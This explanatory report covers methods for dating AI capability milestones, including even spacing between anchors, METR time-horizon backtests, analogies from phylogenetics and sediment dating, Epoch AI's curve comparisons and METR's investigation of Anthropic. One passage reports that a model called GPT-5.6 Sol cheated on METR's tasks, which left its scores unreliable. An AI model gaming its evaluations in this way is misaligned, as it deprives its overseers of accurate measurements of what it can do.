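Month 32 is earlier than the average arrival date, which is month 36, the mean of 24 and 48. Whenever rates differ, dividing the distance by the average rate gives an earlier date than averaging the arrival dates, because a below-average rate delays arrival by more months than an equally above-average rate brings it forward (Jensen's inequality). The forecaster should instead average months per doubling, which here gives six months per doubling and an arrival at month 36. The same applies to a single lineage whose rate is uncertain.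 If four and eight months per doubling are equally likely, the expected date is month 36.

When one developer overtakes another, the best available system can start improving faster even if neither developer has changed pace. Suppose a slow developer doubles its time horizon every eight months, while a rival starts two doublings behind and doubles every four. The rival catches up in month 16. The best system improves at the slow rate until then and at the fast rate afterwards. By month 32 it has completed six doublings. Spacing them evenly gives 5.3 months per doubling, which puts the month-16 level at month 10.7, more than five months too early.

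### A test on METR's measurements

METR's January 2026 scores on Time Horizon 1.1 can be used to backtest the rule, that is, to hide known dates and measure how well the rule recovers them. The anchors are GPT-4, released on March 14, 2023 with a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released on November 24, 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes. They are 986 days and 6.5 doublings apart, so the rule assigns 151 days to each doubling. The table estimates dates for the levels of five other models at that rate. Its last column shows the results with GPT-4o as a third anchor.

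| Model | Time horizon | Real date | Estimated date | Error | Error with third anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | May 13, 2024 | May 31, 2023 | 11 months early | (anchor) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | February 24, 2025 | November 23, 2024 | 3 months early | 7 weeks late |
| o3 | 121 minutes | April 16, 2025 | April 26, 2025 | 10 days late | 3 months late |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | August 7, 2025 | August 28, 2025 | 3 weeks late | 8 weeks late |
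| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | February 5, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | 5 months late | 2 months late |

The largest errors are in the directions the derivation predicts for a speed-up. The time horizon grew by half a doubling in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then by six doublings in the 18 months from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5. GPT-4o came just as the pace changed, where the error should be largest, and the rule's date for its level is almost a year early. Opus 4.6 came after the last anchor, and the rule's date for its level is late.

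The third anchor removes the 11-month error and reduces the error for Opus 4.6 from five months to two, but it makes the dates for o3 and GPT-5 less accurate. The time horizon doubled about every 74 days between GPT-4o and o3, then about every 158 days from o3 to Opus 4.5. The later stretch therefore contains a slowdown of its own, and a slowdown makes the estimated dates between anchors too late.

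#### Which errors are larger than the noise

The GPT-4o result holds even after allowing for measurement error. METR's 95% intervals are 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4, 3 to 10 minutes for GPT-4o and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. Even with the ends of those intervals that make the rule's error smallest (1.6, 10 and 170 minutes), the rule dates GPT-4o's level more than a month early.

The other errors are less certain. Across the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimate ranges from nearly eight months early to one month late. For GPT-5, the three-week error corresponds to only a 10% difference in time horizon, and METR says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

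For Opus 4.6, even the size of the error depends on which version of the scores is used. The January scores predate METR's March correction, so they belong with the original estimate of 14.5 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on METR's work, lists corrected scores for both Opus models, which give an error of a little over four months. Pairing the corrected 12 hours with the uncorrected 320 minutes reduces the error to about three months, but only because the versions don't match. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, which would allow anything from two months early to 16 months late.

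The longest tasks could also bias the result. METR suspects that it has overestimated the length of most of them, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. As a rough estimate, correcting for this would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Lowering Opus 4.5's horizon by 30% moves the estimated date for GPT-4o by a week, but reduces the error for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from three months to about six weeks.

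The slow start is probably not an artefact of measuring in minutes, even though GPT-4 and GPT-4o are in the range where task length is a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures, without converting it into a task length. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's time horizons on a doubling scale. The dates in the table are therefore reasonable for levels of ability, but less reliable for "five-minute tasks", because that label depends on converting ability into task length.

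#### The other two forms of the rule

Equal time per minute does far worse on the same data, dating all four models between the anchors 7 to 18 months too early. Progress measured in minutes sped up greatly, so a straight line between the anchors reaches each level before the models did.

Equal time per milestone does almost as well as equal time per doubling if GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 are the only undated milestones. It puts them six, seven and five months early, an average error of about six months, compared with five for equal time per doubling. But if the forecaster adds o3 to the list, the error for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises to more than ten months, and the average over the four models is nearly seven months, compared with four for equal time per doubling.

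#### Forecasts beyond the last anchor

A forecast published on January 14, 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence was too late in the same way as the date for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured time horizon, at about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The writer, who now works at METR, suspected that progress had sped up and raised the median forecast to 24 hours. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. At seven months per doubling, models would have reached that level in August. The writer then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's estimate was uncertain, but Opus 4.6 had also solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

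Even after a recent speed-up, estimates of future dates can be too early if progress slows again. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the pace since 2024 at one doubling every three and a half months, but expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes much of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and argues that companies can't keep increasing their spending on it so quickly. If the pace returned to seven months per doubling just after Opus 4.5, a forecaster who used the average pace since GPT-4o would estimate a date almost a year too early for a level three doublings higher. Opus 4.6 arrived sooner than either pace implies, but one model with such a wide interval can't show whether progress will slow.

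Later models are poor tests of even spacing because their scores are uncertain. According to Metavert, METR published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and considered none of them robust, because the model had cheated on tasks. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The error of even spacing therefore depends on how METR treats the cheating. With corrected scores for the anchors, even spacing dates the 11-hour level to within a month of the model's evaluation, the 71-hour level about 13 months late and the 270-hour level almost two years late.

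### Evenly spaced evolutionary trees

Evolutionary biologists have used even spacing for years, and have studied what happens when the dates are wrong. An evolutionary tree shows which species share which ancestors. Biologists often know the order of the branch points, where one line of descent split into two, but have dates for only a few. Many of their methods also need branch lengths, which are the times between branch points. The Branch Length Adjuster (BLADJ), an algorithm in the Phylocom software, supplies them. Stoltzfus, Lapp and colleagues (2013), in *Phylotastic! Making tree-of-life knowledge accessible, reusable and convenient*, describe it as simply making the branchings evenly spaced. It works in three steps:

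1. The user supplies the branching order, an age for the root of the tree and an age for at least one other branch point.
2. BLADJ fixes those ages, ignoring any that would make a branch point older than its own ancestor.
3. It spaces the undated branch points evenly between the dated ones.

For example, if two undated branch points lie between one that is 60 million years old and one that is 20 million years old, BLADJ dates them to about 47 and 33 million years ago. This corresponds to allowing equal time between successive milestones. BLADJ has nothing equivalent to a capability scale.

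Molina-Venegas and Rodríguez (2017) tested the effects on trees with known dates in *Revisiting phylogenetic signal*. They simulated 5,000 trees, 1,000 at each of five sizes from 50 to 1,000 species. In these trees, species split at random at a constant average rate and never die out. The researchers kept the ages of 5%, 15%, 25% or 35% of the branch points, always including the root and drawing the others from all periods of the tree. They then replaced the remaining ages with BLADJ's estimates.

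They measured how far the new dates changed the conclusions of a later analysis, but did not report how many years the dates were off by. On each tree they simulated the evolution of nine traits, such as body size, with family resemblance ranging from weak to strong. They then tested for that resemblance on both the true tree and the evenly spaced one, using two standard statistics, Blomberg's K and Pagel's lambda. They counted a false finding when the resemblance was not significant at the 5% level on the true tree but was significant at the stricter 1% level on the evenly spaced tree. Using two levels kept borderline results from counting.

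With K, false findings were very common under every condition, and slightly more common in larger trees. With lambda, errors in either direction stayed below 5% in almost all cases. Molina-Venegas and Rodríguez consider the overly uniform branch lengths the most notable feature of BLADJ's trees. They note that real trees may branch differently from the simulated ones, but expect that real branch lengths would also vary more than BLADJ's.

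The simulated trees had a constant average rate, the condition that favours even spacing, but the spacing still distorted one of the two statistics. The percentages for K and lambda don't apply to AI, but a forecaster can make a similar mistake. If most of the dates in a schedule come from even spacing, the gaps between milestones will look regular, so the forecaster can't use them as evidence that progress is steady or to estimate how much it varies. Any such estimate should use only the anchors.

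Sánchez Reyes, McTavish and O'Meara (2024) compared BLADJ's dates with published ones in *DateLife*, a paper on software of the same name that collects dates from published trees. They took 19 dated trees of finches from 13 studies and re-dated each one with BLADJ, using average dates from the other studies instead of the tree's own. The new dates generally correlated with the originals, but for five studies BLADJ tended to make the branch points near the root too young and those near the living species too old. The largest differences were near the root.

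This is only a partial test of even spacing, because the other studies could also disagree about the dates that BLADJ kept fixed. The researchers had usable ages for 173 of the 253 branch points in their full finch tree, so BLADJ had to space only 80. Botanists often have far fewer usable ages. Molina-Venegas and Rodríguez note that a standard set of plant dates covers 120 groups, fewer than 30% of the 413 recognised families of flowering plants.

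Dating branch points with BLADJ is also easier than most AI forecasting. BLADJ requires an age for the root, and the living species at the other end of the tree are dated to the present, so every undated branch point lies between two known times. If a user gives DateLife no root age and its database has none, the software picks one at random and displays a prominent warning. The trees therefore provide no evidence about milestones AI systems have yet to reach.

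Sánchez Reyes and colleagues also mention that a branch point between two dated ones gets a narrow range of possible ages, which makes the estimate look precise without necessarily making it more accurate. This problem does apply to an AI milestone between two anchors if the forecaster treats the anchors' dates as exact.

### Dating layers of sediment

Sediment cores are closer to AI measurements because they come with a scale. A geologist drills a column of mud from a lake bed, dates a few layers, often by radiocarbon, and estimates the ages of the layers in between. Depth corresponds to distance on a capability scale, and how fast mud builds up corresponds to the progress rate. A straight line between two dated layers gives every centimetre the same amount of time, which corresponds to equal time per unit of score. If mud built up faster later in the interval, the line makes the layers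 in between too old. Similarly, if AI progress sped up between two anchors, the estimated dates of the milestones between them are too early.

Blaauw, Christen and colleagues used real and simulated sediment cores in *Double the dates and go for Bayes* to study how the choice of model and the number and quality of dates affect the result. Their review of published work suggests that most studies of roughly the last hundred thousand years have fewer than one date per thousand years of sediment. Such studies can date a layer to within about a thousand years at best. The title recommends twice as many dates and Bayesian models, which combine the uncertain dates with prior assumptions, such as how fast sediment builds up.

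The advice to collect more dates carries over to past AI milestones. GPT-4o's single extra date removed the largest error in the METR test.

However, a geologist can measure depth with a ruler, whereas a time horizon estimate can be off by a factor of two. Extra anchors close together on the scale may therefore add more noise than information. For instance, o3 and GPT-5 are less than one doubling apart, and the uncertainty in each score is about as large as that distance. Sediment also usually builds up more gradually than AI capability, which rises in steps with each release.

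### When the rule is good enough

Even spacing works best for a past milestone between two close anchors. To decide how close the anchors need to be, the forecaster can choose the largest acceptable error and estimate how much the rate could have varied between them. If the fastest rate was at most twice the slowest, the error is no more than 17% of the gap, so the anchors can be almost a year apart if an error of two months is acceptable. If the rate could have varied fourfold, the same acceptable error requires anchors no more than six months apart. These limits assume that the scores and dates are exact, so any measurement error is additional.

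If the milestones have scores, the forecaster should space them on the scale where past progress was steadiest. For time horizons, that scale counts doublings. Equal time per milestone is a last resort for milestones with a known order but no scores, and the estimates should have a wide range, like the 14 months for B. If the forecast is for when any system first reaches a milestone, both anchors should describe the best system available on their dates.

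Beyond the last anchor, the rule is safe only over short distances. In the METR test, the pace averaged 151 days per doubling since GPT-4, but 93 days since GPT-4o. If the faster pace continues, extending the average pace between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 gives a date about two months too late for a level one doubling beyond Opus 4.5, and about six months too late for a level three doublings beyond it.

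## Measuring how far progress rates differ

If AI progressed at one constant rate, a straight line fitted to early results would predict later ones. A forecaster can test this by fitting a line to the early results and measuring how far its predictions are from the later results.

Two early results are not enough to test a trend line. METR's intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4o (May 2024) are so wide that a line through the two models, assuming a constant doubling time, could predict a time horizon of anything from 2 to 34 minutes for February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that month, has an estimated time horizon of 60 minutes, but its interval starts at 32 minutes, so it does not clearly contradict the line. A proper test needs more models, and preferably more than one measure.

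### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) runs such a test on four measures. Two are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third combines several mathematics benchmarks into one index, and the fourth is a similar index for WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is the time in years since the first result:

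| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning models and other models | Two constant rates |
| Piecewise linear | a + bt, with at most one change of slope | Constant, or one change |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
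| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions:

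1. Fit every curve to the earliest results only. For METR's time horizon, the first fit stops at January 2024, and for the ECI it stops at June 2024.
2. Measure how far each curve misses the results of the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months.
3. Add one more result to the fitted data and repeat.

Epoch AI chose the six-month error as its main criterion before comparing the curves. A company that releases many small upgrades adds many points to the chart, which can look like a burst of progress. To check whether this affected the results, Epoch AI repeated the test with daily values interpolated between record-setting models, and again with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

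Progress has clearly sped up since 2023 on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning split predicted best across these three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so we can't tell from this test whether progress changed pace once or is still speeding up. The two possibilities imply very different dates for milestones a few years away.

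The jump can distort a rate calculated from two anchors if it falls between them. Suppose that the best time horizon doubles every eight months with older models and every four months with reasoning models, and that the switch to reasoning models adds two doublings at once. From six months before the switch to six months after it, the best horizon doubles 4.25 times, or once every 2.8 months, which is faster than the rate for either kind of model. A forecaster who extends that rate assumes that the jump will happen again every year.

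The split is weaker evidence that two lineages progress at different rates during the same period. Almost every record-setting model since late 2024 has been a reasoning model, so splitting by type is nearly the same as splitting by date. Epoch AI acknowledges that in the same few months, companies also gave models more computing power to answer each question and relied more on reinforcement learning. The split also benefits from hindsight, since forecasters in early 2024 had no reasoning models to fit.

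Epoch AI gave every score the same weight, however uncertain it was, which matters for the newest time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact because the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. Epoch AI partly addressed this problem by leaving out one result at a time and checking whether a different curve then fit best. The finding is also based on three measures, two of which, the ECI and the mathematics index, don't depend on METR's longest tasks.

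#### The measure that did not speed up

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that the test's rules are responsible. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies have not recently aimed their reinforcement learning at work under such limits. Another possible explanation is that the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which may be too short to reveal any change of slope.

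If the first explanation is right, the speed-up depends on what companies train for. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training can automatically reward correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Forecasters should not apply the reasoning models' rate to a milestone such as "writes a legal brief that a partner would sign" without evidence from similar work.

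### Differences between developers

The best available model rarely comes from the same company for long. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, but after Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The frontier's rate of progress therefore combines the progress of several companies, and no single company need have progressed that fast.

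The combined revenue of several companies can grow faster each year even when each company's growth rate is constant. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose Anthropic starts with a tenth of the two companies' total revenue, and they keep growing 10-fold and 3.5-fold a year. The total then grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, only because Anthropic makes up more of it each year. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once there is little market share left to take.

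Rates also vary within one company, depending on which part of the work the forecaster measures. In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of its models' log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity reflects pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. Over those three years, the length of tasks that METR found OpenAI's models could complete rose from minutes to hours, so nearly all of that gain must have come from later stages of training and the move to reasoning. A forecaster who tracked only pretraining during that time would have found almost no progress. The chart is imperfect, because OpenAI tested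 the models on a small amount of text and changed how it splits text into tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that its shape is partly an artefact.

#### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that one developer changed pace comes from METR's report on Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR's staff had access to the company's data from August 12 to October 29. According to Mowshowitz, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

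The public version contains less detail because Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of the redacted material: estimates of acceleration in training, the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

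The main public result uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The whole interval is above 1, so by this test Anthropic's rate of progress has not been constant. METR's overall judgement, which also takes in the redacted evidence, is that progress on well-specified tasks has become about twice as fast, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the statistical one because it allows for the index being misleading. The index covers mostly tasks that are easy to check, and Infobae reports METR's concern that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast.

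METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the speed-up is 1.9-fold, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold and everything else about 1.2-fold. The 80% is a judgement, and Xataka notes that METR's researchers did not all agree on it. The researchers are more confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration, because training compute grew no faster than before.

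Employees gave far higher estimates in informal polls, saying the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. Work that depends on computing time or a colleague's decision takes as long as before.

METR accepts donations but no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains. The acceleration was larger than many people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one either. The team's surprise makes it less likely that its expectations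 biased the result, but outsiders still can't check most of the evidence.

#### Catching up, or spending more

Naam accepts that Anthropic has sped up but argues that much of the change came from catching up with the frontier. A company that starts behind can copy methods that others have shown to work, so it can progress faster than the leaders until it catches up. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year on an index where the frontier gained 14. A 1.9-fold speed-up would raise Anthropic's rate to 19 points a year, about 36% faster than the frontier's old rate. A forecaster estimating when any system will first reach a milestone should use the 36%, because the rest of the speed-up only brought Anthropic up to the frontier's old rate.

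Catching up can explain why a company approaches the frontier quickly, but once the company leads, it has nobody left to copy, and its rate should fall back towards the frontier's old rate. Testing this requires scores from after Anthropic took the lead, many of which come from unreleased models.

Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding, which rules out only faster growth in training compute. A company can also hire more researchers, buy more data, run more experiments and pay for more AI agents. Spending on agents counts both as an input and as a contribution from AI. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

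The cause affects how long the faster pace can last. If Anthropic caught up, the extra speed should already be fading. If it spent more, the pace depends on whether its budget can keep growing as quickly. If AI is doing more of the research, each new model could raise the pace further. METR saw no strong sign of bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the investigation and has little confidence in that conclusion.

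#### OpenAI's version of the index

OpenAI also publishes a rate from its own version of the ECI. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the frontier has risen by 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version since August 2025, and by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's since late 2024. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, those rates correspond to doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months.

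The 17% difference may not reflect a change of pace. The two figures cover different periods and use different benchmarks, and OpenAI says its models score higher on its own version than on the original. A forecaster also can't compare OpenAI's 16.4 points with Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration, because the first is a rate and the second is a ratio of two rates on a different index. Finding out which company is progressing faster would require testing both companies' models on the same benchmarks and fitting each company's scores over the same months.

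### Leaders and followers

Comparisons between countries, or between closed and open-weight models, usually take the form of a lag: the follower reaches a level some months after the leader. A lag contains information about rates. Suppose that at time t the follower reaches the level the leader had reached g months before. Then:

follower's rate = leader's rate when it passed that level × (1 − growth in g per month)

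If the follower's lag behind the leader stays constant, both progress at the same rate. If the lag grows from six months to nine over a year, the follower takes 12 months to cover what the leader covered in nine, so its rate is 75% of the leader's. If the lag shrinks from nine months to six over a year, the follower covers 15 months of the leader's progress in 12, so its rate is 125% of the leader's.

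The formula compares the follower with the leader's past, so the lag can stay constant while the gap in time horizon widens. If the leader's time horizon doubles every eight months, a follower eight months behind is one doubling behind. If the leader speeds up to a doubling every four months and the follower does the same eight months later, the lag is still eight months, but the follower ends up two doublings behind.

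METR's original test gives a rough measurement for Chinese open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes, close to that of GPT-4 from March 2023, which put it about 18 months behind. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had a time horizon of 18 minutes, close to the 19 minutes of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June, which put it about six months behind. The best Chinese open-weight models therefore made roughly the same progress in three months as the leading American models had made in 15 months.

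Forecasters should not extend that rate, because the two models come from different companies and the figure partly reflects DeepSeek overtaking Alibaba, not progress at a single company. Both horizons are also in the range of 2 to 30 minutes, where small differences in success make large differences in the score. Still, the comparison shows that a lag can change by a year within a few months, so a forecaster who uses a lag to date a follower's milestone should first measure it at several capability levels. If the follower reached a 30-minute horizon eight months late, a two-hour horizon nine months late and a five-hour horizon ten months late, the lag is growing, and the forecast should use a slower rate for the follower.

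### Differences between kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines whether other kinds of work follow the same trend as software. An early version found roughly similar time horizons for software, mathematics contests, science questions, video understanding and self-driving cars, but a much shorter one for operating a computer. The final version covered nine domains. METR reports similar exponential trends in the other domains, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

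When two kinds of work improve at the same rate from different levels, the gap between them stays the same in doublings, but the delay in time depends on the rate. Screen work is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind programming. That is a delay of 2.8 to 3.5 years at METR's long-run rate of 196 days per doubling, but 1.6 to 2 years at 3.6 months per doubling. A forecaster who measured the delay when progress was slow and still used it after progress sped up would date the screen-work milestones too late.

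The 3.6-month doubling time comes from METR's update of November 20, 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. It implies a tenfold increase per year, compared with the 3.3-fold increase that *METR Time Horizons* derives from the original seven-month doubling. METR had raised the possibility of a doubling time of three to five months as early as its first report, but based on only six models.

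The same update reports that the models failed to design useful AI evaluations, a task that calls for judgement. This is a measurement at one time, so it shows that judgement is behind but not how fast it is improving. To estimate that rate, METR would need to give the same assignment to older and newer models and have the same people grade the results without knowing which model produced them. A pass-or-fail grade would still show no progress while every model fails. A graded score, such as the number of hours needed to fix each design, would show progress earlier.

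### Real work inside AI companies

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult, so results from companies' own projects are a useful check on both the level of capability and the rate of progress. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

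Agents' success rates vary with the kind of work. From August to October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Success rates differ more between narrower tasks. Agents succeeded 35% of the time at launching a training run, less than half their success rate at monitoring one. OpenAI breaks down the results for only one period, so they can't show which kinds of work are improving fastest.

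Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, also for one period. Naam calculates from the two companies' data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. The horizons predicted from ECI scores and METR's data are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

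Those ratios are about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months each. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas a company's own experts can finish the same task up to ten times faster, so a task that METR would call two hours long might count as 12 minutes at OpenAI. A tenfold difference accounts for 3.3 of the five doublings. Messier work would have to account for the remaining factor of three or four.

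#### Whether real work is improving more slowly

OpenAI's four percentages allow a rough check of Naam's larger claim, that the gap at 80% success is growing. If each band of tasks is represented by its midpoint in doublings, 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, an S-shaped curve through the two success rates gives a horizon for each month:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
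| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's measurements since 2023 suggest, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. They diverged because the curve of success rate against task length became flatter. In March, success fell by nearly half, from 23% to 13%, when task length doubled. In October, it fell by about a quarter, from 46% to 35%. Agents had become much better at long tasks, but the flatter curve implies that they still often failed at short ones.

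The 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the data. This calculation has no data points near 13 or 16 minutes, so both figures depend on extending the curve well below two hours. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 31% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 32 minutes and its doubling time about five months, while the 50% horizon would change by less than ten minutes. Naam's 80% estimate deserves more weight than the one in the table because he uses OpenAI's fuller data, which include shorter tasks. But a slow rise in the 80% horizon doesn't show that performance on real work as a whole is falling further behind performance on the benchmarks.

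The 50% rate is the relevant one for milestones where someone checks the work and discards the failures, and it is close to METR's. The 80% rate matters more for milestones that require an agent to work unsupervised, and on OpenAI's data it may be several times slower.

The mix of tasks adds uncertainty to both. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. The success rates understate progress if staff began to hand over harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they learned which tasks to avoid. The series also has a version problem like METR's, because OpenAI first reported such figures in September and then changed its method for the November report. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* described the September figures as showing that agents needed human help on more than half of four-to-eight-hour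 tasks. A forecaster should therefore take both ends of a trend from the November series.

### The measured rates side by side

A progress rate is safe to reuse only for milestones of the same kind, measured in the same way. The table gives doubling times for sources that measured a time horizon, and points or ratios for the others. The last column gives the 95% interval if there is one, and otherwise the main reason for caution.

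| What is progressing | Measure and source | Period | Rate | Interval or caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, mostly software | 50% time horizon, METR | Since 2019 | Doubles every 196 days | Joins two versions of the test |
| Best models, mostly software | 50% time horizon, METR | Since 2023 | Doubles every 131 days | Depends on the mix of tasks |
| Best models, mostly software | 50% time horizon, Kinniment and colleagues | November 2026 update | Doubles every 3.6 months | New, longer tasks |
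| Reasoning models against others | ECI, time horizon and mathematics index, Epoch AI | 2023 to early 2026 | 2 to 3 times as fast | Split is nearly a split by date |
| Models on WeirdML V2 | Index, Epoch AI | To early 2026 | No acceleration | About one year of data before reasoning models |
| Best models | ECI, Epoch AI's estimate | Since late 2024 | 14 points a year | About 5 points per doubling |
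| Best models, as OpenAI tracks them | OpenAI's version of the ECI | Since August 2025 | 16.4 points a year | Favours OpenAI's models |
| Anthropic's models | AECI, METR's investigation | Since October 2025, against before | 1.9 times as fast | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Agents on OpenAI's research tasks | 50% horizon, calculated from OpenAI's percentages | March to October 2026 | Doubles every 5 months | Two bands of task length |
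| Agents on OpenAI's research tasks | 80% horizon, calculated from OpenAI's percentages | March to October 2026 | Doubles every 19 months | Could be as short as 5 months |

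## Fitting a trend and solving for the date

Most forecasters who use time horizons fit a line through many measured models instead of working from two anchors. They calculate the doubling time from the line's slope and extend the line to the level they care about. Using more models averages out some of the error in individual scores. The estimated date still depends on which models and years are included in the fit, and on whether progress follows a straight line.

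### From measurements to a date

1. Plot every measured model, with its release date on the horizontal axis and the base-2 logarithm of its time horizon on the vertical axis. One unit up is then one doubling.
2. Choose which models to keep.
3. Fit a straight line. If it rises by b doublings a month, the doubling time D is 1/b months.
4. Solve for the date T at which the line reaches the target:

T = t₀ + D × log₂(H*/H₀)

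H₀ is the time horizon on the starting date t₀, and H* is the target. The logarithm is the number of doublings between them.

The slope can change a lot depending on which models are included in the fit. Suppose the best model gains two doublings a year for two years. A line fitted to the best models at the start, after one year and after two years gives a doubling time of six months. At the end of the second year, a company also releases two small, cheap models that are only one and two doublings above the starting level. A line fitted to all five models gives a doubling time of 11 months, although the best models are improving as fast as before.

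As with two anchors, a forecast of when any system will first do something should use only models that were at the frontier when they were released. METR skipped some older models in its January revision because they were far from the frontier and unlikely to affect the trend. A forecast of when cheap models will reach a given level should be fitted to cheap models. Fitting only frontier models introduces a small bias, because a model that scores high by luck is more likely to count as a record.

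### When AI can do a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours, based on a working year of 2,000 hours. METR counts the hours a person spends on a task, so using the 730 hours in a calendar month would put the target two doublings too far away.

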